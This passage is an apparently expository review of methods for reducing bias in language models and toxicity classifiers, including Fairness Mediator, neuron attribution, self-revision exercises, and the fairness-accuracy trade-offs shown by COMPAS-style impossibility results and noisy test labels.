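Suppose the prober gives three groups probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which are a distance of about 0.30 from equal probabilities. The program stops once the distance falls below 0.03, so it would stop at probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, where the distance is 0.02. Each adjustment follows the prober's gradient, as attackers do when they fool classifiers with small changes to an input. The program takes at most 20 steps and keeps every value within a set range of the original.

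The prober doesn't keep learning as the adversary in adversarial training does, so it is easier to fool. Elazar and Goldberg found that dialect information remained even after training against an adversary that did keep learning. The model's answers to questions are therefore a better test than the prober's predictions.

Xiao and colleagues tested four Llama models with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The table shows bias scores for Llama 2 (7B), where zero is neutral and a negative score means the answers go against the stereotype. The comparison method, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), trains the model further on texts with the groups swapped.

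| Questions about | Ambiguous: original | CDA | Fairness Mediator | Answer given: original | CDA | Fairness Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11.86% | 2.15% | 0.07% | 4.52% | 1.14% | 0.35% |
| Appearance | 4.79% | −1.24% | −1.75% | 13.72% | 1.01% | 0.85% |
| Religion | 9.68% | 2.57% | −1.29% | 10.14% | 2.53% | −1.19% |
| Social class | 7.57% | −0.52% | −0.48% | 10.43% | 3.45% | 0.75% |
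| Race | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.70% | 0.80% | 0.39% |

Across all nine categories, Fairness Mediator reduced bias by an average of 80.4% on ambiguous questions and 84.4% on questions whose context gives the answer. The first figure exaggerates the method's lead over CDA because it is the average of the percentage changes in each category. Fairness Mediator's tiny change for race, from 0.07 to 0.00, counts as a 100% reduction, while CDA's change from 0.07 to 0.13 counts as an 86% increase. Without race, the lead shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20.

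The adjustment lowered accuracy on BBQ by 3.63%, compared with 4.31% for CDA. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to overcorrection. For example, the adjusted model may answer "the girl" when the context says that a boy is good at math. Accuracy was also low before the adjustment. On the age questions, the highest accuracy at any adjustment strength they tried was 37.7%, while guessing among three options gives 33.3%. Random answers also have a bias score near zero, so the low scores are weak evidence that this model's answers are good.

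On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places on all four models. The program stops as soon as the prober finds no strong link to any group, so it probably changed almost nothing on those questions. The loss on BBQ better shows the program's effect on questions that involve a group.

Training the probers took about two minutes, compared with 15 hours for CDA, but the time per answer tripled, from 0.050 to 0.152 seconds. The researchers trained separate probers for each category and tuned the adjustment strength on a tenth of that category's BBQ questions. An assistant that answers questions on any subject would need a way to choose which probers to apply.

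### Equal shares or real ones

Equal probabilities, the goal of Fairness Mediator, are not always the right target. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) compared the gender split that models associate with various professions with both an even split and US labor statistics. Llama and Qwen models showed notable bias relative to the labor statistics but none relative to an even split. Further training brought two Llama models 50% to 62% closer to the labor statistics.

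The right target depends on the question. According to those statistics, 92% of dental assistants are women, and a model should report that figure when a user asks for it. But if someone mentions a dental assistant without giving a gender, the statistic does not justify assuming the person is a woman. A method that equalizes every association could make the model less likely to assume a gender, but also less accurate when asked for the figure.

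### Finding and editing biased neurons

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, look for the individual neurons that contribute most to a stereotype. They begin with words that strongly suggest a group to the model. GPT-4 proposes candidates, and the researchers put each one into sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is", then calculate the entropy of the model's predictions:

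entropy = −sum over groups of p × log(p)

An even split between male and female has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. The words with the lowest entropy are the most useful for finding bias. For gender in Llama 3.1, they included "nurturing", "gentle" and "cheerleader".

The next step scores each neuron that feeds into the model's final layer:

contribution = activation × average slope of (1 ÷ entropy) as the activation rises from 0 to its actual value

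Forward attribution gives a neuron a high score if it makes the model more certain of the person's group. Backward attribution starts from the group instead. It gives the model sentences that differ only in the group they name, and scores each neuron by how much it makes the model's choice of stereotyped words differ between them. Both methods then fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value, whatever the model is writing.

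On StereoSet, where 50% is neutral, forward attribution lowered Llama 3.1's stereotype score from 77.3% to 68.8% for gender and from 77.0% to 67.9% for professions. The model still ranked sensible sentences above unrelated ones about as often as before. Editing randomly chosen neurons generally worked less well, which is evidence that the attribution step helps.

The method did particularly well on WinoBias, a test of whether a model assigns "he" or "she" according to occupational stereotypes. Llama 3.1 originally chose the stereotyped pronoun 25.3 points more often than the other one, and backward attribution cut this difference to 1.0. Accuracy on BBQ, averaged over gender, nationality and religion, also shows the cost:

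| Method, Llama 3.1 | Ambiguous questions | Answer given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 91.2% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 75.1% | 86.1% |
| Model checks its first answer for bias | 87.7% | 73.0% |
| Forward attribution | 66.5% | 88.9% |
| Backward attribution | 74.5% | 89.0% |

Checking the first answer for bias did best on ambiguous questions, but it apparently also made the model reject answers that the text supported. Backward attribution was nearly as good as a plain instruction on ambiguous questions and lost less accuracy on other questions.

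### Teaching a model to revise its answer

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, tried to make self-correction more reliable by borrowing five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In stereotype replacement, the model identifies a stereotype, explains why it may be wrong and replaces it with a fairer statement. The other exercises have it imagine someone who contradicts the stereotype, look for facts about the individual, take that person's perspective, or describe a positive encounter with a member of the group. (The model has had no such encounters, and the researchers don't claim that it thinks as a person does.)

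The exercises were taught to the model in three ways. "Show" describes an exercise in the prompt, with or without a worked example. "Train" fine-tunes the model on 500 biased statements with step-by-step corrections, plus 100 general examples. Llama 3.3 (70B) wrote the training examples. "Revise" has the model answer normally, then instructs it to correct any bias in that answer.

The table shows results for prompts without a worked example. The neutral score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and 0 on the other two tests.

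| Model and method | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | BBQ, ambiguous | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), none | 65.2 | 58.3 | 7.4 | 27.7 |
| Train | 64.2 | 56.9 | 4.4 | 26.1 |
| Revise | 45.8 | 45.1 | 2.3 | 12.0 |
| Train and Revise | 49.1 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 63.5 | 57.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Train | 63.3 | 57.6 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Revise | 47.7 | 47.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Train and Revise | 45.3 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

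Most of the benefit comes from revision, and training alone changes little. Some improvements are also smaller than they look. Training and revision together moved Llama's StereoSet score from 58.3 to 43.9, which means the model now chose the opposite of the stereotype more often than the stereotype. Its distance from the unbiased score of 50 therefore fell only from 8.3 to 6.1, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance.

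The headline result is a mean bias as low as 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Mean bias is the average distance from the neutral value on five tests, not the percentage of answers that are biased. Qwen's published scores average about 1.7 after revision and 7.8 before it, so its bias was already fairly low. The reasoning tests cover common sense and school science, so they wouldn't reveal the overcorrection that Lin's team found on BBQ. Raj and colleagues report bias on BBQ but not accuracy.

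On Llama 3.3 (70B), revision raised the bias on BBQ questions with a given answer from 0.4 to 2.4. With the version of "Show" that includes a worked example in the prompt, BBQ bias was exactly zero on all three models, but Llama 3.1's StereoSet score fell to 29.6, a stronger preference than the original and in the opposite direction.

In longer text, the effect of revision on Llama 3.1 depended on the subject. A classifier judged how continuations portrayed people from different groups. For prompts about how much respect people receive, revision cut negative portrayals from 20.9% to 13.1%. For prompts about occupations, revision raised negative portrayals from 0.5% to 7.5%, although positive portrayals rose too. Perhaps the revised texts mentioned prejudice that the originals hadn't. Revision also doubled the response time because the model has to answer twice.

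Raj and colleagues also retested backward attribution and found more bias than with no treatment in 14 of 18 comparisons across three models. This casts doubt on Lin's results but doesn't refute them. On ambiguous BBQ questions, backward attribution and two quite different methods each raised Llama 3.1's bias score from 7.4 to between 22 and 25. Because the methods failed so similarly, the cause may be a difference in how the team ran them.

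### When reducing one bias worsens another

Developers often aim a correction at one kind of bias and check only that kind afterward. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested what happens to the others. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

- Logit steering finds a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, "He is" from "She is", and removes it in the next-to-last layer.
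- Activation patching removes the same direction in the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing tells the model to avoid a particular kind of stereotype and gives examples of neutral statements.
- BiasEdit trains small networks that adjust the weights of one layer until a stereotype and its opposite become about equally likely.

Each method targeted gender, profession, race and religion in turn, which made 160 experiments. After each one, the researchers tested all four categories on StereoSet, for a total of 640 evaluations. They combined bias and coherence in one score:

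combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above an unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite. If coherence is 90 and S is 60, the combined score is 90 × (100 − 60) ÷ 50 = 72.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted category in only 20.6% of experiments, and it worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations on untargeted categories. If those results were independent, about two thirds of the experiments would have significantly lowered the score in at least one of the three other categories. But a loss of coherence alone can lower the combined score, so the 31.5% figure doesn't measure how often another bias increased.

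On average, the methods even lowered the combined score for categories they targeted. Targeting profession lowered the score for profession by 3.16 points. Targeting race lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and for profession by 3.20.

The methods differed a great deal when judged only by whether the preference for stereotypes fell in the targeted category:

| Method | Experiments in which the preference fell |
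|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | 35.0% |

This measure is generous, since it counts a fall from 52 to 30 as a success even though 30 is much further from 50. BiasEdit also had an advantage because it was trained on StereoSet sentences. Its results varied most, and in one case it lowered coherence by more than 20% in a category it wasn't targeting. In Raj's later test, Llama 3.3 (70B) scored zero on StereoSet after editing with BiasEdit, which indicates either an extreme reverse preference or a broken model.

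Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and the smaller ones generally lost more. Qwen2.5-3B became both less coherent and more biased. Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between concepts. If a model learned about religion from texts that also discuss gender roles and ethnicity, changing how it represents gender will also affect how it represents religion.

This is plausible, but religion also had the fewest test items, only 78. A single changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points, so some of the large swings may be noise. Side effects can also be beneficial. When Raj and colleagues taught their exercises using only examples about gender, bias in other categories fell by up to 14.8 percentage points. Those exercises are not specific to any group, unlike a direction that separates "he" from "she".

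### From StereoSet to current assistants

The side-effect rates in this experiment probably don't apply directly to the assistants people use now. The ten models are small and old, and only three were tuned for chat or instructions. Larger models lost less coherence, but a trend between 1 and 7 billion parameters is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

StereoSet scores are also based on the probabilities a model assigns, not the answers users read. For example, after "My neighbor is Hispanic," an assistant may assign equal probability to "He doesn't speak English" and "He went to college and is a teacher" but still give a Hispanic user worse advice. Chand and colleagues acknowledge other problems with the test, including grammatical errors, items that may not reflect harmful stereotypes and a focus on English-speaking cultures.

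Newer models still show a preference for stereotyped answers. Without correction, the three models in Raj's study scored between 57.6 and 60.0 on StereoSet, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored highest. Lin's team measured 77.3% for gender on Llama 3.1 with a different version of the test, so the size of the preference depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

The warning about side effects applies to an assistant more readily than the numbers do, because a developer can check for side effects in the assistant's own answers. After complaints about its answers on Algerians, for example, the developer could ask the same safety question about dozens of nationalities, religions and occupations before and after the correction, repeating each question several times to allow for chance. The test should also include questions whose answers depend on the group, such as who fasts during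 Ramadan. If the assistant became vague about those, it would have lost useful knowledge, even if its advice about being alone with a stranger no longer varied by group.

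## When fairness costs accuracy and when it only appears to

The accuracy losses reported in papers on reducing bias can have three different causes, though the papers often describe them simply as a trade-off for fairness. Sometimes the texts contain too little information for any classifier to avoid the loss. Sometimes a better method would have avoided it. In other cases, wrong test labels make the new classifier look worse than the old one when it isn't. A platform has to accept the first kind of loss, but a developer can replace a poor method and a researcher can correct bad labels.

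### Equal meaning or equal errors

The best-known limit emerged from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that equal reliability made unequal error rates unavoidable, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

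The same thing can happen with toxicity. Suppose a classifier gives every text a score of either 0.8 or 0.05, and a platform flags the texts at 0.8. Each of two groups has posted 1,000 texts:

| | Scored 0.8, toxic | Scored 0.8, harmless | Scored 0.05, toxic | Scored 0.05, harmless | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 40 | 40 | 760 | 5% | 80% |
| Group B | 480 | 120 | 20 | 380 | 24% | 96% |

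The classifier is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are toxic and 5% of those scored 0.05. Yet the false positive rate (FPR) is almost five times as high in group B. Half of that group's texts are toxic, compared with a fifth of group A's, so more of its texts get the high score, and one in five of those is harmless. Chouldechova's equation gives the exact relationship. If p is the toxic share and precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, then

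FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × TPR.

For group B, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24. If two groups have the same precision but different toxic shares, and some flags are wrong, FPR and TPR can't both be equal across the groups. A classifier with group A's error rates in both groups would flag 400 toxic and 25 harmless texts in group B. Its flags would be right 94% of the time in group B and 80% in group A, so moderators would have a reason to treat the same flag differently in each group.

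Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. Their examples were defendants, patients and advertising. Applied to toxic text, their three conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that toxic texts have the same average score in both groups, and that harmless texts do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same share of toxic texts.

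A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its toxic share p. If toxic texts average s and harmless ones average t in both groups, then

p = p × s + (1 − p) × t.

This can hold at two different values of p only if t is 0 and s is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his coauthors also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The result applies to both human moderators and software.

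These theorems describe a conflict between two kinds of fairness, but a platform that chooses equal error rates also loses accuracy. With calibrated scores, flagging every text above 0.5 produces the fewest errors. If the platform raises one group's threshold to 0.7, texts from that group scored 0.6 stay up, although six in ten of them are toxic. Only more informative scores can reduce this loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's bound on decisions that are independent of group is also a real limit, and biased labels can inflate all of these limits.

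Equal accuracy across groups is another goal, and equal error rates don't guarantee it when the proportion of toxic text differs between groups. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) states that only random prediction can achieve both in that case.

A classifier can have equal error rates and equal accuracy across groups when its miss rate equals its false alarm rate. For example, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in every group is 80% accurate in each, whatever share of the group's content is harmful. A platform may still have good reasons to want fewer of one error than the other.

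### Pareto fronts and the best possible classifier

To find out whether greater fairness requires a loss of accuracy, researchers compare many classifiers on both measures. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The classifiers that no other dominates form the Pareto front. Moving along the front trades accuracy for fairness or the reverse, while a classifier behind the front could improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Because the front includes only classifiers that have been tested, a new method may improve on it.

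*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best tradeoff between fairness and accuracy that any classifier could achieve. The method requires only each example's group and a soft label c, the probability that the correct label is positive. For toxicity, c could be the share of annotators who called a text toxic. Even the best classifier gets a text wrong with a probability of c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. If half the texts have a c of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, the lowest possible error rate is (0.1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 25%.

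To make the decisions fairer, the best classifier moves the groups' thresholds apart. If the goal is to flag the same share of each group, the thresholds are

0.5 ± λ ÷ (2 × the group's share of the data).

With λ = 0.1, a group that makes up 20% of the data gets a threshold of 0.75, and one that makes up 80% gets 0.44. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing it affects fewer texts. A program searches for the λ that reduces the difference between the groups to the permitted level, and repeating the search for several levels traces the curve. A second version equalizes TPR.

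In tests that included synthetic data and US census records, competing fairness methods almost always made more errors than the estimated curve shows for the same level of fairness. Sharma, Koç and colleagues attribute the exceptions to an algorithm that optimizes a different bound. A method's distance from the curve is therefore the part of its accuracy loss that a better method could avoid.

Applying this to toxicity would be harder. According to Nanda and colleagues, most texts in Civil Comments have only four or six raters, so a single vote changes c by 17 to 25 percentage points. If the raters share a bias against a dialect, the estimated curve will have the same bias.

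### Training toxicity classifiers for equal accuracy

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, traced a front for toxicity classifiers. Their goal was equal accuracy in two groups. Accuracy can't guide training directly because it changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so they used the ordinary training loss instead, weighted so that rare labels count more. They call the resulting measure Group Accuracy Parity (GAP):

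GAP = (weighted loss in group 1 − weighted loss in group 2)²

total = α × weighted loss on all texts + (1 − α) × GAP

At α = 1, training does not account for the groups, and a lower α puts more weight on parity. Training a new classifier for each of five values of α would have taken about 500 minutes. Training a second network that supplies the classifier's weights for any α took about 260 minutes in all.

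The experiments used 24,783 tweets from Davidson's collection, split into African American English (AAE) and standard English, and about 89,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, split by whether they were about men or women. Every classifier in the table has the same BERT encoder, and the results are averages of five runs.

| α | Tweets: accuracy gap | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: F1 | Comments: accuracy gap | Comments: accuracy | Comments: F1 |
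|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 88.9% | 0.71 | 3.9 points | 84.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 88.5% | 0.70 | 3.3 | 84.6% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 0.69 | 2.6 | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 87.7% | 0.67 | 1.5 | 84.5% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 87.3% | 0.66 | 0.3 | 84.4% | 0.58 |

On the tweets, closing the gap by one point cost a little under 0.3 points of overall accuracy. On the comments, it cost less than 0.1. Accuracy on AAE tweets rose from 84.5% to 87.3%, while accuracy on the more numerous standard English tweets fell from 90.4% to 87.4%. (The formula gives accuracy no weight at all when α is 0, so a classifier that guesses could satisfy it. The last row matches a separate experiment that kept the ordinary loss, so the training behind it probably did too.)

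The study also shows that a method can lose more accuracy than fairness requires. At its fairest setting on the tweets, Xia's adversarial training had a gap of 2.4 points and an accuracy of 86.3%. A loss function that aims at equal miss rates reached the same gap with an accuracy of 87.9%, 1.6 points higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Xia and colleagues, who wanted to reduce false positives, not equalize accuracy.

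Accuracy is also a poor guide on both datasets. About 14% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be about 86% accurate, better than every classifier in the table, with a gap of only 1.3 points between men and women. As the gap closed, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but F1, which is sensitive to missed toxic texts, fell from 0.65 to 0.58, so accuracy greatly understates the loss in performance.

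The tweets have the opposite problem. Annotators labeled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic, so false alarms can account for at most about 3 points of the original classifier's 15.5% error rate on AAE. Nearly all the other errors must be tweets that annotators called toxic and the classifier did not. The new classifier may have raised its accuracy on AAE simply by flagging more AAE tweets. If many of the toxic labels are wrong, equalizing accuracy this way made the treatment of AAE speakers worse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of annotation bias but used the labels unchanged.

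Fairness training does not always lower average performance. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease extended the GAP loss to several groups and tested it on a classifier that detects which of seven groups a post is about. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The largest difference between groups fell from 21.9 to 5.5 points, and the average over groups rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. Most of the gain came from small groups. Balanced accuracy rose from 65.0% to 79.0% for posts about Native Americans but fell from 86.9% to 83.9% for posts about Black people. On a second dataset, the average stayed the same.

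A likely reason is that the ordinary classifier had learned little about the small groups and so had room to improve. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, similarly notes that a loss is inevitable only if nothing can improve accuracy for the worst-off group. Other researchers have improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had.

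### When the test labels are wrong

Suppose annotators label 300 of 1,000 posts in a dialect as toxic, and 60 of those labels are wrong. The other 700 labels are correct, so 240 posts are really toxic. One classifier copies the annotators exactly, and another is always right:

| | Copies the labels | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured from the labels | 100% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 94% | 100% |
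| FPR measured from the labels | 0% | 0% |
| True FPR | 7.9% | 0% |
| Toxic posts missed, measured from the labels | 0% | 20% |
| Toxic posts missed in reality | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who replaced the copying classifier with the perfect one would report a spurious six-point loss in accuracy and a sharp rise in misses. The researcher would also overlook the benefit, because under these labels the 60 harmless posts that the copying classifier flags count as correct decisions. Measurements of fairness can therefore be as wrong as measurements of accuracy, as *How to be fair?* (2024) points out for biased datasets in general.

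Real methods fall between these extremes. Suppose a debiased classifier differs from the copying one only in that it no longer flags 50 posts, and its measured accuracy is 5 points lower. True accuracy rises by 3 points if 40 of the 50 had wrong labels, but falls by 3 if only 10 did. The measured loss is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the method helped. The same is true of the small drop in F1 after Zhou's relabeling. The rise in perplexity after AUROC adaptation is a different kind of drawback, since perplexity does not depend on toxicity labels.

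*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Varshney, 2019) presents a proof that for any biased dataset there are ideal distributions on which the same classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible. The proof doesn't show that any of these distributions describes the real world, which has to be tested on data with better labels. According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), Wick and colleagues simulated fair test labels in 2019 and found that accuracy rose with fairness.

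In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) found the same pattern without simulated labels. They used records of 856 school students that include both human predictions of how each student would do and the actual results. They trained models on the predictions with ten fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against other human predictions but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the first test did worse on the second.

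This is good evidence that biased labels can reverse a ranking of methods, but the dataset is small and contains no text to classify for toxicity. Toxicity also has no equivalent of an exam result, so a researcher can only replace one set of human judgments with a more careful one.

*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Shah, 2023) took the opposite approach and added bias to the training data but not to the test data. Many standard fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. A simple model trained on the right data often beat them on both counts. The data were tables, such as credit records, but the result fits Zhou's findings on relabeling.

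### What a fair comparison of methods needs

To compare the accuracy of two toxicity classifiers convincingly, researchers need to recheck the test labels, but only for texts on which the classifiers disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those texts don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the classifiers disagree on 200 of 10,000 texts, dialect speakers need to read only those 200, without knowing which classifier flagged them. Unlike the review of the German newspaper comments, this procedure favors neither system. To turn the counts into error rates, researchers also need a random sample to estimate how many texts in each group are actually toxic.

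Both methods should also start from the same base model, since a larger encoder can easily hide the accuracy lost to a fairness method. The measure must also suit the method's output. Defrance and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each group on a census task. AUROC fell from 81.2% to about 69.5%, but the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions stayed at about 79%, the same as without any fairness method. Because thresholds produce decisions rather than scores, the drop in AUROC has little practical meaning.

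Results for each group need confidence intervals. In the Davidson experiment, the remaining gap is 0.1 points with a spread of less than 0.1, but that spread covers only differences between training runs. The researchers set aside a random tenth of the tweets for testing. That sample has about 900 tweets in AAE and 1,600 in standard English, so the margin of error for the gap is about 2.7 points. Only about 30 of the AAE tweets would be labeled harmless, too few for a useful estimate of the FPR.

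When two classifiers judge the same texts, the difference in their accuracy and the uncertainty in that difference both depend on the texts that only one of them gets right. Suppose a new classifier corrects 40 of the old one's errors and makes 25 new ones. The net gain is 15 texts, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(40 + 25) ≈ 16, so the gain could be due to chance.

Finally, researchers should report false alarms and misses separately for every group. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a classifier has stopped flagging friendly African American English or is flagging more of it.

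Some published comparisons meet several of these conditions:

| Comparison | Test labels | Same base model | Repeated runs | Errors by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, equal accuracy | Original annotations | Yes | Five | Accuracy only |
| Nanda and colleagues, biased labels | Human labels, cleaner than most of the training labels | Yes | Five | Averages over 13 identities, none specific to misses |
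| Defrance and colleagues, school data | Actual results | Yes | Five | Several measures, but not for toxicity |

None of the toxicity studies in this table meets all the conditions. Nanda and colleagues come closest, because their test labels were better than most of their training labels, though still crowd judgments. Surana's comparison of three training methods used one base model and reported measures of both false alarms and misses for each identity, also against crowd labels. Zhou's and Xia's teams both left out misses in AAE. A team could compare the methods properly with a few hundred careful labels if it trained the relabeled, adversarial and ordinary classifiers on one encoder, gave the ordinary one a separate threshold for each dialect, and had AAE speakers judge the disagreements.
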